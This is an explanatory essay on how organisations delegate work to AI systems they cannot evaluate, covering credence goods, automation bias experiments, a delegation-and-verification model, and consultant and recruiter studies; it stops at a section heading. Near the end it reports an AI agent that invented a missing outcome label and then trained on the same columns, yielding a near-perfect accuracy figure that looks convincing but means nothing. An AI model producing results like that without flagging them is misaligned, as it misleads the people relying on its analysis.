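# How organisations delegate work to AI when they cannot judge its competence

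## Handing over work one cannot check

Delegating to an AI system means giving it a task while a person or an organisation stays responsible for the result. Suppose the manager of a building supplies firm has to decide whether an AI system will write the firm's contracts with its suppliers. A solicitor takes a week over each contract and charges accordingly. The AI system produces a draft in a minute or two, and the draft looks right, with numbered clauses, defined terms and a cap on liability. But the manager has never studied law and may not notice if the draft leaves out a protection that the firm badly needs. The contract would still bind the firm, which might discover the omission in a dispute three years later, or never.

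The manager in this example is the decision-maker, the person who decides that an AI system will do certain work. In a small firm, the decision-maker probably also types the request and does the checking, which means trying to find errors in the AI's output before anyone uses it. In a ministry or a hospital group, different people usually do these jobs, and the decision-maker can commit the organisation to thousands of AI outputs without looking at one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists the features of a task that affect how safely one can hand it over. Two of them matter a good deal here: verifiability, which is how hard and costly it is to confirm that the result is right, and reversibility, which is how far one can undo its effects. A signed contract is hard for this manager to verify and hard to undo.

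### Two gaps in knowledge

The manager lacks two kinds of knowledge that are easily confused. Domain expertise is knowing the work well enough to tell a good result from a bad one. Tool knowledge is knowing what a given AI system does well and badly. A solicitor who has never used the system has only domain expertise, and can spot a bad indemnity clause when reading one but does not know which of forty clauses need a slow reading. The firm's IT lead may have only tool knowledge, having watched the system handle thousands of documents and noticed that it loses track of cross-references in long ones, but cannot tell whether an indemnity is any good. An in-house lawyer who has drafted with the system every day for a year has both kinds of knowledge.

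A manager needs legal knowledge to judge an indemnity and knowledge of the particular system to see where it goes wrong, and training in one does not supply the other. Knowledge of the tool also goes out of date faster. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, reviewed results from 2023 to 2026 and found that where AI systems overtook human experts on a well-defined task, they had repeatedly gone from well below the experts to matching or beating them in one to two years. A manager who banned a system in 2024 after finding it hopeless at contracts may well be enforcing a judgement about software that is no longer sold.

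A few trials won't supply tool knowledge either, because an AI system can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard. By contrast, when a human drafter handles a difficult clause well, that is decent evidence that they can handle the easy ones. Researchers often call AI's uneven capability a "jagged frontier", after an experiment with management consultants in which AI helped on some realistic tasks and lowered performance on others that seemed similar. A paper on the experiment first circulated in 2023 and was published in Organization Science in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

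*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats unevenness as an information problem. Users care about reliability on the task in front of them but see at best an average. Gans compares the system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks it has mastered, and the planks between them sag more the longer the span. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who will accept an average span of up to 6 metres is right to stay off, although the 5-metre figure looks safe. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones.

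A walker who could see the pylons would use the short spans and refuse the long ones, and so would benefit from a bridge that a blind walker ought to avoid. People who cannot see where an AI system is reliable make both mistakes, handing over work where it is unreliable and keeping back work that it does well. How far a real benchmark understates the risk depends on how its makers picked the questions, which the bridge analogy takes as given. Even an accurate average score is based on a different mix of tasks from the contract manager's.

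### A purchase whose quality stays hidden

The manager is buying what economists call a credence good, a product or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced this category, adding it to an older classification by the economist Phillip Nelson. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) illustrates Nelson's classification with petrol (everyone knows what it is), clothes (the buyer inspects them before paying) and wine (the buyer learns by drinking it). Car repairs, medical treatment and legal services are the usual examples of credence goods. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how customers still worry after the repair is done and they have paid the bill.

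That literature is mostly about experts who know more than their customers and might cheat them. AI drafting can pose a problem even when the vendor is honest, because it may be that neither the vendor nor the manager knows how well the system writes supply contracts for a firm like this one. An AI-drafted contract is a credence good only for a buyer who lacks the domain expertise to assess it. A solicitor can learn most of what there is to know by reading it carefully before signature, much as a shopper can inspect a coat before buying it.

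A decision-maker who can't judge quality still has to report something, and will often use a proxy measure that is easy to count, such as contracts finished per week or calls avoided. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base an economic theory on the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. The first cost falls with computing power, while the second depends on human time and experience and hardly falls at all. Each cost can be high or low, which gives four zones of work, two of which hold work that is still hard to automate. In the "safe industrial zone", automation is cheap and people can afford to verify the output, which roughly describes the solicitor using an AI drafter. The manager is in the "runaway risk zone", where automation is just as cheap but verification costs too much. Catalini and colleagues argue that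 in this zone using unverified output becomes rational for each firm individually, and that the output can satisfy the countable measures while missing what people wanted.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Engineers and psychologists faced a version of this problem in cockpits and control rooms decades ago. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley proposed terms that people in the field still rely on. "Use" is a neutral term for an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. For example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course and ran aground because its automated navigation had failed and the crew did not step in.

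Disuse is the opposite error of neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse mainly to false alarms, which they attribute to designers forgetting how rare the dangerous condition is. If a fault occurs in one case out of a thousand, an alarm that catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of healthy cases will produce about ten false alarms for each true one, and operators soon learn to ignore it.

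"Abuse" here means that designers automate a function, or managers introduce automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. It involves neither malice nor an attack on the system. The contract manager would commit abuse by buying the system and telling an office assistant to check the drafts, without providing training or setting aside time for the work. Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse by operators, so if the assistant checks AI drafts carelessly, the cause may be the manager's careless decision.

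A related problem is premature substitution, which means replacing people with AI before there is sound evidence that it does all of their work well enough. It often occurs together with abuse, but abuse concerns how the new arrangement affects the people who remain and their work, while premature substitution concerns the lack of evidence about the AI.

Some misuse comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Many tools work by flagging problems, so if an AI reviewer flags nothing in a supplier's draft, a tired reader will take that as an all-clear. Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found this tendency, but a recent model gives a reason to doubt that it explains every bad act of delegation.

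### What checking is worth

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, consider a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and accept whatever comes back, or give it to the system and check the result. If the check turns up an error, the worker discards the AI's version and does the task by hand after all. Write p_a for the AI's chance of getting the task right and p_w for the worker's. The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that the checker finds. When the worker delegates the whole task it can end well in two ways. Either the AI was right, or it was wrong, the checker noticed, and the worker's own version was right:

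success = p_a + (1 − p_a) × detection rate × p_w

For illustration, Huang and colleagues set the AI's success rate (p_a) at 0.65 and the worker's (p_w) at 0.75. If the worker detects 80% of the AI's errors and redoes that work by hand, delegation succeeds at a rate of 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.86, which is better than either the worker or the AI alone. Delegation and manual work break even when the detection rate equals (p_w − p_a) / ((1 − p_a) × p_w), here 0.10 / 0.2625, or about 38%. A worker who catches a third of the AI's errors therefore improves on unchecked delegation, but the organisation still has a lower success rate than it would with manual work.

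The 80% figure is generous. Huang and colleagues use a curve to relate a checker's effort to the share of errors found. The most able checker in their example finds two thirds of the errors at full effort, which brings success to about 0.83.

The last term of the formula also matters because finding an error helps only if somebody can then do the task properly. Suppose the manager, writing a contract alone, would get it right one time in five. Even if the manager noticed every error in the AI's drafts, redoing the faulty ones would add only 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07 to the success rate. The manager's checking is worthwhile when the flagged drafts go to the solicitor.

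### Sudden switches and rational over-delegation

In the second half of the model, the worker weighs success against effort. In the worked example, the worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure, and subtracts the effort of doing or checking the work. The organisation gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and subtracts only 30% of the worker's effort.

For any fixed amount of checking, the worker's payoff is a straight-line function of the share of work delegated. Unless the line is flat, its highest point is at one end, so the worker delegates either nothing or everything. A slight change in the worker's skill or the AI's reliability can tip the slope from negative to positive, which makes the best choice jump from delegating nothing to delegating everything. The model therefore predicts abrupt switches between manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation,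 rather than gradual shifts.

A little training in how to check AI output can make results slightly worse, because it can tip a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. In the example, this happens to a quick worker, for whom a task done by hand takes 1 unit of effort. The worker does everything by hand up to a certain level of checking skill, and just past it delegates everything and checks with about three quarters of full effort. The detection rate at that point is roughly 35%, slightly below the break-even rate, so success falls from 0.75 to 0.74.

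The all-or-nothing pattern arises partly because the model is linear in the share of work delegated. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the square of that share, a range of partial delegation appears. When they let tasks vary in difficulty, the boundaries become less sharp. Under both changes, there are still regions where delegation lowers the organisation's result.

Those regions contain people who check poorly, for a reason unrelated to bias. The table shows two such workers, one slow and one quick, who have so little skill at it that no amount of checking is worth the effort.

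| Worker | AI's chance of success | Worker's payoff by hand | Worker's payoff from unchecked AI | What the worker does | Success rate | Organisation's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (a task by hand costs 2.5) | 0.65 | 2.0 | 3.1 | Delegates, unchecked | 0.65 | 4.9 |
| Quick (a task by hand costs 1) | 0.65 | 3.5 | 3.1 | Works by hand | 0.75 | 7.2 |
| Quick, after the AI improves | 0.70 | 3.5 | 3.8 | Delegates, unchecked | 0.70 | 6.2 |

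The slow worker knows that the AI is right only 65% of the time. Accepting its output is still worthwhile for the worker, who saves 2.5 units of effort and loses 1.4 to expected failures. The organisation's result from this worker, however, falls from 6.75 without AI to 4.9 with it. In this model, access to AI can lower the organisation's result only because the worker and the organisation value success, failure or effort differently. One remedy that Huang and colleagues examine is to reward checking where the organisation can observe it. This narrows the range of conditions in which AI access harms the organisation, but does not eliminate it.

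In the quick worker's two rows, better AI lowers the institution's success rate. When the AI's chance of success is 0.65, this worker does the task by hand. At 0.70 the worker delegates it, even though the AI is still less reliable than the worker, so the success rate falls by five points when the AI improves by five. Once the AI's chance of success passes 0.75, even unchecked delegation succeeds more often than this worker does by hand. But an organisation that upgrades its software in steps could spend some time in the range where delegation lowers the success rate, while its performance figures for the software keep rising.

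Evidence that real workers behave like this is limited. Huang and colleagues fit the model to a single clinician reading chest X-rays, counting a case as a success only if the reading matched the experts on all 14 possible conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output in 39.5%. From this they infer a detection rate of 9.3%, compared with a break-even rate of about 28%. But there were only 38 cases, so the success rates represent 17, 14 and 15 cases, and the inferred detection rate depends on one X-ray. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to fill in the model from data, and the sample is too small to support more than that.

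### When nobody knows the AI's chance of success

The model is static, with one worker and one task. It leaves out learning, so checkers neither get better with practice nor lose the skill of doing the work themselves. It also leaves out false alarms, in which a checker rejects output that was fine. In the X-ray exercise, Huang and colleagues set aside the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician seemed to have overridden a correct AI reading. This omission could matter a lot for an unsure checker. If a checker wrongly rejects one good output in five and redoes it by hand, with the usual one-in-four chance of error, the success rate falls by about 0.03 and the break-even detection rate rises from 38% to about 50%. A manager without legal training who checks contracts would presumably raise many false alarms.

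A more serious limit for a manager like this one is that the model takes p_a as given. With the worker's success rate held at 0.75, the checker has to find two thirds of the AI's errors for delegation to break even if the AI succeeds half the time, but less than a quarter if it succeeds 70% of the time. Somebody who can't tell which of these systems they have bought can't tell whether their checking is enough. They may also not know the detection rate or how often their own staff get the work right.

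Huang and colleagues do consider workers with wrong beliefs. If the quick worker in the table believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%, that worker delegates without checking, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. This 10-point drop is twice the 5-point error in the belief. Workers who underestimate the AI do more by hand, which protects the organisation from some bad delegation but also loses some of the gains that good checkers would have made.

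Delegating can be right even when p_a is unknown. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study a person who is unsure both how accurate an AI system is and how well its aims match their own. Even if the aims match perfectly, being willing to hand over every kind of decision requires an extremely demanding condition they call total trust. On learning that the system expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, the person must come to expect the same. Handing over one kind of decision requires far less, and can be right in expectation even when the aims match imperfectly, provided that the system is accurate enough on that kind of decision. For the contract manager, this narrows the question from whether the system is good at law to whether it is good enough at two-page supply agreements for small sums. So far, though, the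 manager's only basis for judging that is a sales demonstration.

Evaluation support is any test, rule, adviser or method that helps a decision-maker judge AI output they could not judge alone. The most direct form is local validation, which means testing a system on the buyer's own cases before and during use. This lets an organisation estimate p_a for itself. For instance, the building-supplies firm could have the system redraft thirty contracts the firm has already signed, and pay the solicitor to mark the new drafts before any AI draft goes to a supplier.

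## Experiments on accepting a machine's wrong answer

The building-supplies firm could estimate how often its AI drafter goes wrong by having it draft thirty test contracts. Whether people act sensibly on such a figure is a separate question, which psychologists began testing in flight simulators long before AI drafters were available.

### Silence and false prompts in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. The 80 students steered with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. For half of them, the computer announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this group that the computer could be wrong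 but said the gauges were always accurate.

The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. Six times it gave no alert when the student needed to act, which could lead to an error of omission (missing a problem because the aid did not flag it). Six times it gave a false prompt, which could lead to an error of commission (following the aid although better information contradicts it). According to Aviation Today (2000), students with the aid missed about 41% of the unflagged events, compared with 3% for students without it, and obeyed about 65% of the false prompts despite having accurate gauges in front of them.

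The paper's abstract reports that the students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this holds only for the events on which the aid failed. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same experiment, also gives results for the 88 events on which the aid was right. On those, the aided students averaged 83.0 correct responses and the others 71.9. Over all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.7 and the others 83.7.

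A manager looking only at the totals would keep the aid, and might be right to, but the margin was small. Each event that the aid handled correctly added about 0.13 correct responses, and each failure removed about 0.52. At those rates, the aid would stop improving the total once it failed on about a fifth of events. This calculation also treats every event as equally important, although in a real aircraft missing an engine fire is far more serious than answering a radio call late.

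On average, the students thought that the aid flagged 81% of events, when it flagged 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they relied on it. An accurate reliability figure, which local validation provides, might therefore not have helped them much. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

These were students working for course credit, but professional pilots did no better in a related test. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all of them shut the engine down without looking at those indicators, then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

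Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 more students. Some worked in pairs, some were told in training that they must verify every prompt, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each prompt. None of these measurably reduced errors of either kind. The training instruction was roughly what a manager says when telling an assistant to check everything carefully. The pairs were an imperfect test of adding a second reviewer, because the second crew member also had multiplication problems to solve, though most second reviewers in offices have other work too. Only a short lesson on the two kinds of error and how they arise helped, cutting errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but leaving errors of omission unchanged.

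### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked whether people's reliance on AI depends on how much they already know about it. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aeroplane, with some or all of its features obscured, was friendly or hostile. Most then saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

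Horowitz and Kahn scored each respondent's background in AI with an index that combined familiarity, experience and a short quiz. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident about a subject. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a bit rely on it too much, and people who know a lot have some idea of its limits.

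This explanation is plausible, and it fits the manager who has used a chatbot for a month and now wants to automate the legal work. But the data support it less firmly than the sample size suggests. The curve plots how often people switched, whether or not the advice was right, so it can't show by itself that 25% was too much or 20% too little. In the practice rounds, respondents got an average of 2.65 out of five right, while guessing between two answers would give 2.5. People who are close to guessing have little to lose by taking advice. The upper end of the curve also describes few people, since three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to almost 0.9.

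At the low end of the curve, one cause of disuse is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discard an algorithm in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm would help. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier work in which people's distrust grew after they saw a system fail, even if it was normally reliable, which suggests that a single bad contract could end a useful trial. Their own respondents followed a human adviser more often than an AI when the adviser had been extensively tested, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in training. The assurance of extensive testing raised switching towards AI advice by less than two percentage points, so a vendor's general claim to have tested a product may sway people less than one would expect.

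### Misjudging one's own ability

In the experiments described so far, people received advice whether they wanted it or not. Fügener and colleagues (2022) studied delegation itself. People and an AI system shared a classification task. In some versions of the experiment the person could pass cases to the AI, and in others the AI could pass cases to the person. When the AI delegated, the pair outperformed the AI alone. When people delegated, they gained little. They were willing to use the AI, but had a poor sense of which cases they would get wrong themselves. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) summarises the finding as people misjudging what they know and so delegating knowledge work to AI poorly.

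Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, conclude from the same experiment that people delegate poorly when they cannot observe where the machine is strong. This is a separate problem, and solving it would leave the first in place. Suppose an AI system answers 70% of customer queries correctly, whatever the query, while a worker gets 90% right on one half of the queries and 40% on the other, or 65 out of 100 overall. The worker does best to keep the first half and hand over the second, which yields 45 + 35 = 80 correct answers. A worker who cannot tell the halves apart and hands over 50 queries at random can expect 67.5, fewer than the 70 expected from giving the AI everything, even if the worker knows the AI's success rate exactly.

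Fügener and colleagues did not test delegation by a worker's manager, who might judge the worker's ability better or worse than the worker does. A manager has no pride invested in that ability and may have records, such as complaints and repeat calls, that show where the worker struggles. But the worker has at least a sense, though an unreliable one, of which queries are harder, and a manager who has never done the job lacks it. The mistakes a manager sees also come disproportionately from difficult cases, so the manager may well underrate the everyday work that staff get right without anyone noticing.

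Managers also tend to delegate in bulk. In the example, a manager who moves all the queries to the AI will see the success rate rise from 65% to 70% and will probably call the project a success. But the rate has fallen from 90% to 70% on half of the queries, and no report will show that a good division of labour would have produced 80% overall. If the manager has dismissed the worker, that division is no longer available.

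### Consultants and a case the AI got wrong

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level, and tested them on work close to their own. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave researchers the phrase "jagged frontier". Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, and some had GPT-4 plus training materials on writing prompts. Their performance could affect their bonuses.

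About half of the consultants did 18 small tasks that suited the AI, all on developing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks and worked 25% faster, and graders scored their answers more than 30% higher. Consultants who had done worse on an initial test gained the most, but those who had done better also gained a good deal. A company that kept AI away from this work would have made the error of disuse and missed these large gains.

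The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed how one should read it. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when given all the materials.

| Consultants | Correct recommendation | Average time | Graders' score for coherence (out of 10) |
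|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompt training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Training in writing prompts seems to have lowered accuracy further, although the difference between trained and untrained AI users is statistically weak (p = 0.08). The same training had slightly improved the shoe work, but it apparently didn't teach people when to stop trusting the tool.

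The last column of the table should worry a decision-maker without domain expertise. The graders judged how clear, persuasive and well reasoned each recommendation was without knowing which brand was correct, much like a manager reading an analysis they had commissioned. AI raised the scores of both right and wrong recommendations. When its estimated effect is added to the unaided averages, a wrong recommendation written with AI scored about 7, and a right one written without AI about 6. These figures are rough because only about 20 unaided consultants got the case wrong. Still, a reader who chose between recommendations by how well they were argued would often have chosen the wrong one.

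The brand case is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The software is more than three years old, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model can bring any given task within AI's range. They also adjusted the case through several rounds of pretests until GPT-4 struggled with it, so the 19-point drop does not measure how often consultants meet such cases. Their participants were early in their careers, and more senior people might have been warier. The finding about people may last. These consultants could mostly solve the case on their own and did not have to use the AI's answer, yet many of them took it.

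### Recruiters with a better tool

Better AI may not solve this problem, even if it makes fewer mistakes. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes a field experiment in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI tools of differing quality. According to Yao's summary, the recruiters with a high-quality tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving, while those with a weaker tool put in more effort and judged the applications more accurately.

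The recruiters may have been behaving rationally, like the quick worker in the model by Huang and colleagues. If a tool is nearly always right, an hour of tedious checking finds very few errors, and the benefit of avoiding a bad hire goes mostly to the employer. Calling this behaviour a bias may lead an organisation to choose the wrong remedy, because training on automation bias won't help much if recruiters have correctly worked out that nobody rewards checking.

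The result doesn't mean that employers should buy worse tools, since a good enough AI beats careful human work even when nobody checks it.

### What newer experiments add

Many of the more recent studies find the same behaviour in different tasks. Yao describes preregistered experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people adopted an AI's suggestions without examining them closely, and felt more confident even when it had already made mistakes. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Liu and Liu cite a similar result from Croom (2026), who found that using an AI assistant raised investors' confidence in how well informed they were more than it improved their judgement. If confidence rises with AI use, a decision-maker can't learn much by asking staff whether the tool is working for them.

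The software can still fail roughly as GPT-4 did on the brand case, by not using a crucial fact available to it. Liu and Liu inserted a one-paragraph risk disclosure, such as a settlement payment or a debt limit, into company filings from 12 US firms, then asked language models for an investment judgement. In a short excerpt, the paragraph raised their main model's stated probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. As they surrounded it with more unrelated text from similar filings, the effect shrank until they could not distinguish it from the effect of inserting neutral text. Even when the text was as long as a book, the model could still find and report the disclosure for all 12 firms when asked directly.

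A manager who spot-checks an AI analyst by asking whether it noticed the debt limit would therefore get a correct answer but be falsely reassured. Stronger models kept responding at greater lengths. The largest open-weight model that Liu and Liu tested still responded to the paragraph at full length, while a more capable production model's response fell by about half. Their best remedy was to put a structured summary of the relevant facts right before the request for a judgement, which raised the effect at full length to 8.5 points. But identifying those facts takes domain expertise, or at least a well-designed extraction step.

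Other studies have examined how months of AI use affect that expertise. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026), also described by Yao, practising patent lawyers produced better drafts with AI. On a later task without it, only the senior lawyers outperformed a control group. The junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their scores were more often either good or poor, possibly because some had learned from the AI while others had relied on it instead of learning. Yao also cites a study of endoscopists whose detection rate for precancerous growths, in procedures without AI, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced it. A firm that relies on its solicitor to catch the AI's errors therefore has to allow for the possibility that the solicitor will become worse at catching them.

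### Software with a job title

The way an organisation describes its software might also affect how closely people check it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their company already listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. The researchers then gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Everyone in the same field reviewed the same documents, but one group read that an AI tool had produced them, another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee under their supervision, and a third that the author was Alex, a human employee.

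Across the 813 managers in the final analysis, the "AI employee" label had no detectable average effect on any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose companies already put AI agents on their organisation chart. This group found about 37% of the errors when the drafts were labelled as a tool's work and about 30% when they were labelled as an AI employee's. Under the AI employee label, they also assigned about 9 percentage points less responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system. The human label produced no comparable drop in errors found.

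Much of the coverage omitted that the result applies only to a subgroup. Fortune (2026) reported that people identified fewer errors when the document came from an AI employee, and BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) puts the drop at 18%, but neither mentions the subgroup. An executive who read either would infer a general effect that the full sample does not support. If the survey's 23% held among the 813, the subgroup contained fewer than 200 people, spread over three labels.

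Another difficulty with the comparison is that managers in the "tool" group read that they had recently started using it, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers might reasonably check a new tool's work more closely, so some of the effect could come from the implied track record rather than the word "employee". However, Alex the human had also been there for six months, and managers checked his drafts no less well than the tool's, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

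The same managers asked for a second reviewer much more often when the drafts came from an AI employee (about 72%) than when they came from the tool (50%), even though an unnecessary request cost them money. Wiles and colleagues worry that these requests replace careful checking, but they could also be sensible. The payment scheme rewarded managers for asking when they had found fewer than half of the errors, and on average they found fewer than half. By that standard, the managers in the subgroup made better decisions about when to ask for help under the "AI employee" label. Whether an organisation gains from this depends on who the second reviewer is. It is useful to pass a doubtful contract to a solicitor, but not to another manager who can't read contracts.

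The study's most useful finding may be that managers missed more than half of the errors whichever label was used, even though they were reviewing documents from their own field and had nothing else to do for 20 minutes.

### Advice-takers and people who set policy

Most of this research tests people who accept or reject an answer, and few studies test the executives who decide that AI will do the work. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public partly by arguing that identifying aircraft is a job for relatively junior personnel, not people in the White House. That is a fair defence of their sample, but it also implies that the results may not apply to whoever buys the identification system.

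An executive usually has weeks to decide and can ask for advice, so the inattention of a student handling a joystick and four gauges may not be the right comparison. But the student could check instruments that were always accurate. An executive often has only proxy measures and reports from staff, whose confidence in AI may have risen faster than their judgement, and more time doesn't help much without better information.

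An executive's decision can also make operators' errors more likely. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. They attribute the accidents partly to an established organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An experiment on the crew alone would measure how readily they accepted the machine's answer, but would not show that their organisation had made accepting it normal practice. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) therefore address their advice on training, design and procedures to organisations' leaders as well as to users.

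Colaiacovo and Koning (2026) come closer to testing the people who make such decisions. They surveyed 199 founders of North American technology start-ups, who decide what their firms delegate. According to Buteau's summary, the founders gave an average probability of 74% that they would assign customer service to people working with AI, compared with 42% for people alone and 39% for AI alone. The arrangement they favoured depends on a person noticing the AI's mistakes, which the pilots, consultants and managers in the other experiments often failed to do.

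Colaiacovo and Koning also showed the founders either optimistic or pessimistic information about how well AI handles customer service. Compared with the pessimistic version, the optimistic one raised their estimates of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to let AI work alone by about 4. But founders with similar beliefs about the AI's competence still differed widely in what they would delegate, perhaps because they weighed the risk to their customers or their brand differently. Better evidence about performance would therefore change some decisions but leave many unchanged. The founders answered questions about an imagined case, and the survey did not track what they later delegated.

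## Twenty professionals and an AI analysis with a hidden flaw

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company delegate a realistic piece of work to an AI agent, then questioned them about what it had produced. The participants were five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. They all had the same agent (GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6), the same assignment and 30 minutes, and they talked aloud as they worked.

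The assignment was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, so that a product manager could decide whether the feature was worth engineers' time. A major US company had used the same assignment to assess applicants for data science jobs, who had several days to complete it and no AI. Participants had to hand in a notebook, a document that combines code, its results and a written explanation.

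People now often ask AI for help with work outside their own occupation. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) classified more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages for OpenAI and found that 16.8% concerned tasks from another occupation. When they excluded generic work such as writing emails, the share was 43.5% overall and 75% among designers.

### Predicting a made-up answer

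The participants worked with a sample dataset about office life. One version, documented in vivainsights' *pq_data* (2025), has columns that include after-hours work, time spent on email and the size of each person's internal network. No column records who left. Participants learned this from the brief, and their instructions were to invent or simulate the missing label, the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

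In pilot tests, Ma and colleagues gave the agent only the brief. It made up a label from some of the columns, then trained a model to predict that label from the same columns. Suppose it labels as "left" anyone who spends more than 10 hours a week working after hours and has fewer than 30 colleagues in their network. The last column of the invented table below shows who really left, which neither the agent nor anyone reading the notebook could know.

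| Employee | After-hours work (hours a week) | Colleagues in network | Made-up label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 20 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| Ben | 3 | 65 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| Chloe | 11 | 25 | Left | Left | Left |
| Dev | 4 | 50 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| Ewa | 14 | 70 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| Femi | 2 | 22 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

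The prediction matches the made-up label for all six employees, so the notebook would report 100% accuracy. But the prediction matches what really happened for only three of them. The model has learned the rule that the agent used to make up the labels. Testing the model on rows kept out of its training, as analysts normally do, would not reveal the problem, because the agent labelled those rows with the same rule.

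In the study, the reported accuracy was typically about 90% or higher. It can fall below 100% if, for instance, the agent adds some randomness to the labels, which also makes the result look more believable. Even with real labels, 90% accuracy might mean little, because if one employee in ten leaves, a model that predicts everyone will stay is right 90% of the time.

This error is called label leakage, a type of data leakage, and people were making errors like it long before AI agents wrote code. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) found reports of data leakage in 17 research fields, affecting 329 papers. They also re-ran studies that predicted civil wars and found errors that nobody could have caught by reading the papers. By 2025 their count of affected papers had reached 648, across 30 fields, according to *A Grammar of Machine Learning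 Workflows* (2026).

Leakage doesn't always trigger an error message. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy as a typical sign of leakage. A data scientist who sees 95% accuracy on a problem as hard as predicting resignations may therefore be suspicious, while a product manager may see the same figure as a reason to fund the project.

A sound notebook could have excluded the columns that defined the label from the model, or used data from earlier weeks to predict a label built from a later week. It would also have clearly labelled the results as only a demonstration until somebody supplied real personnel records, because no analysis of these data could show whether the model predicts departures.

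### Who finished and who understood

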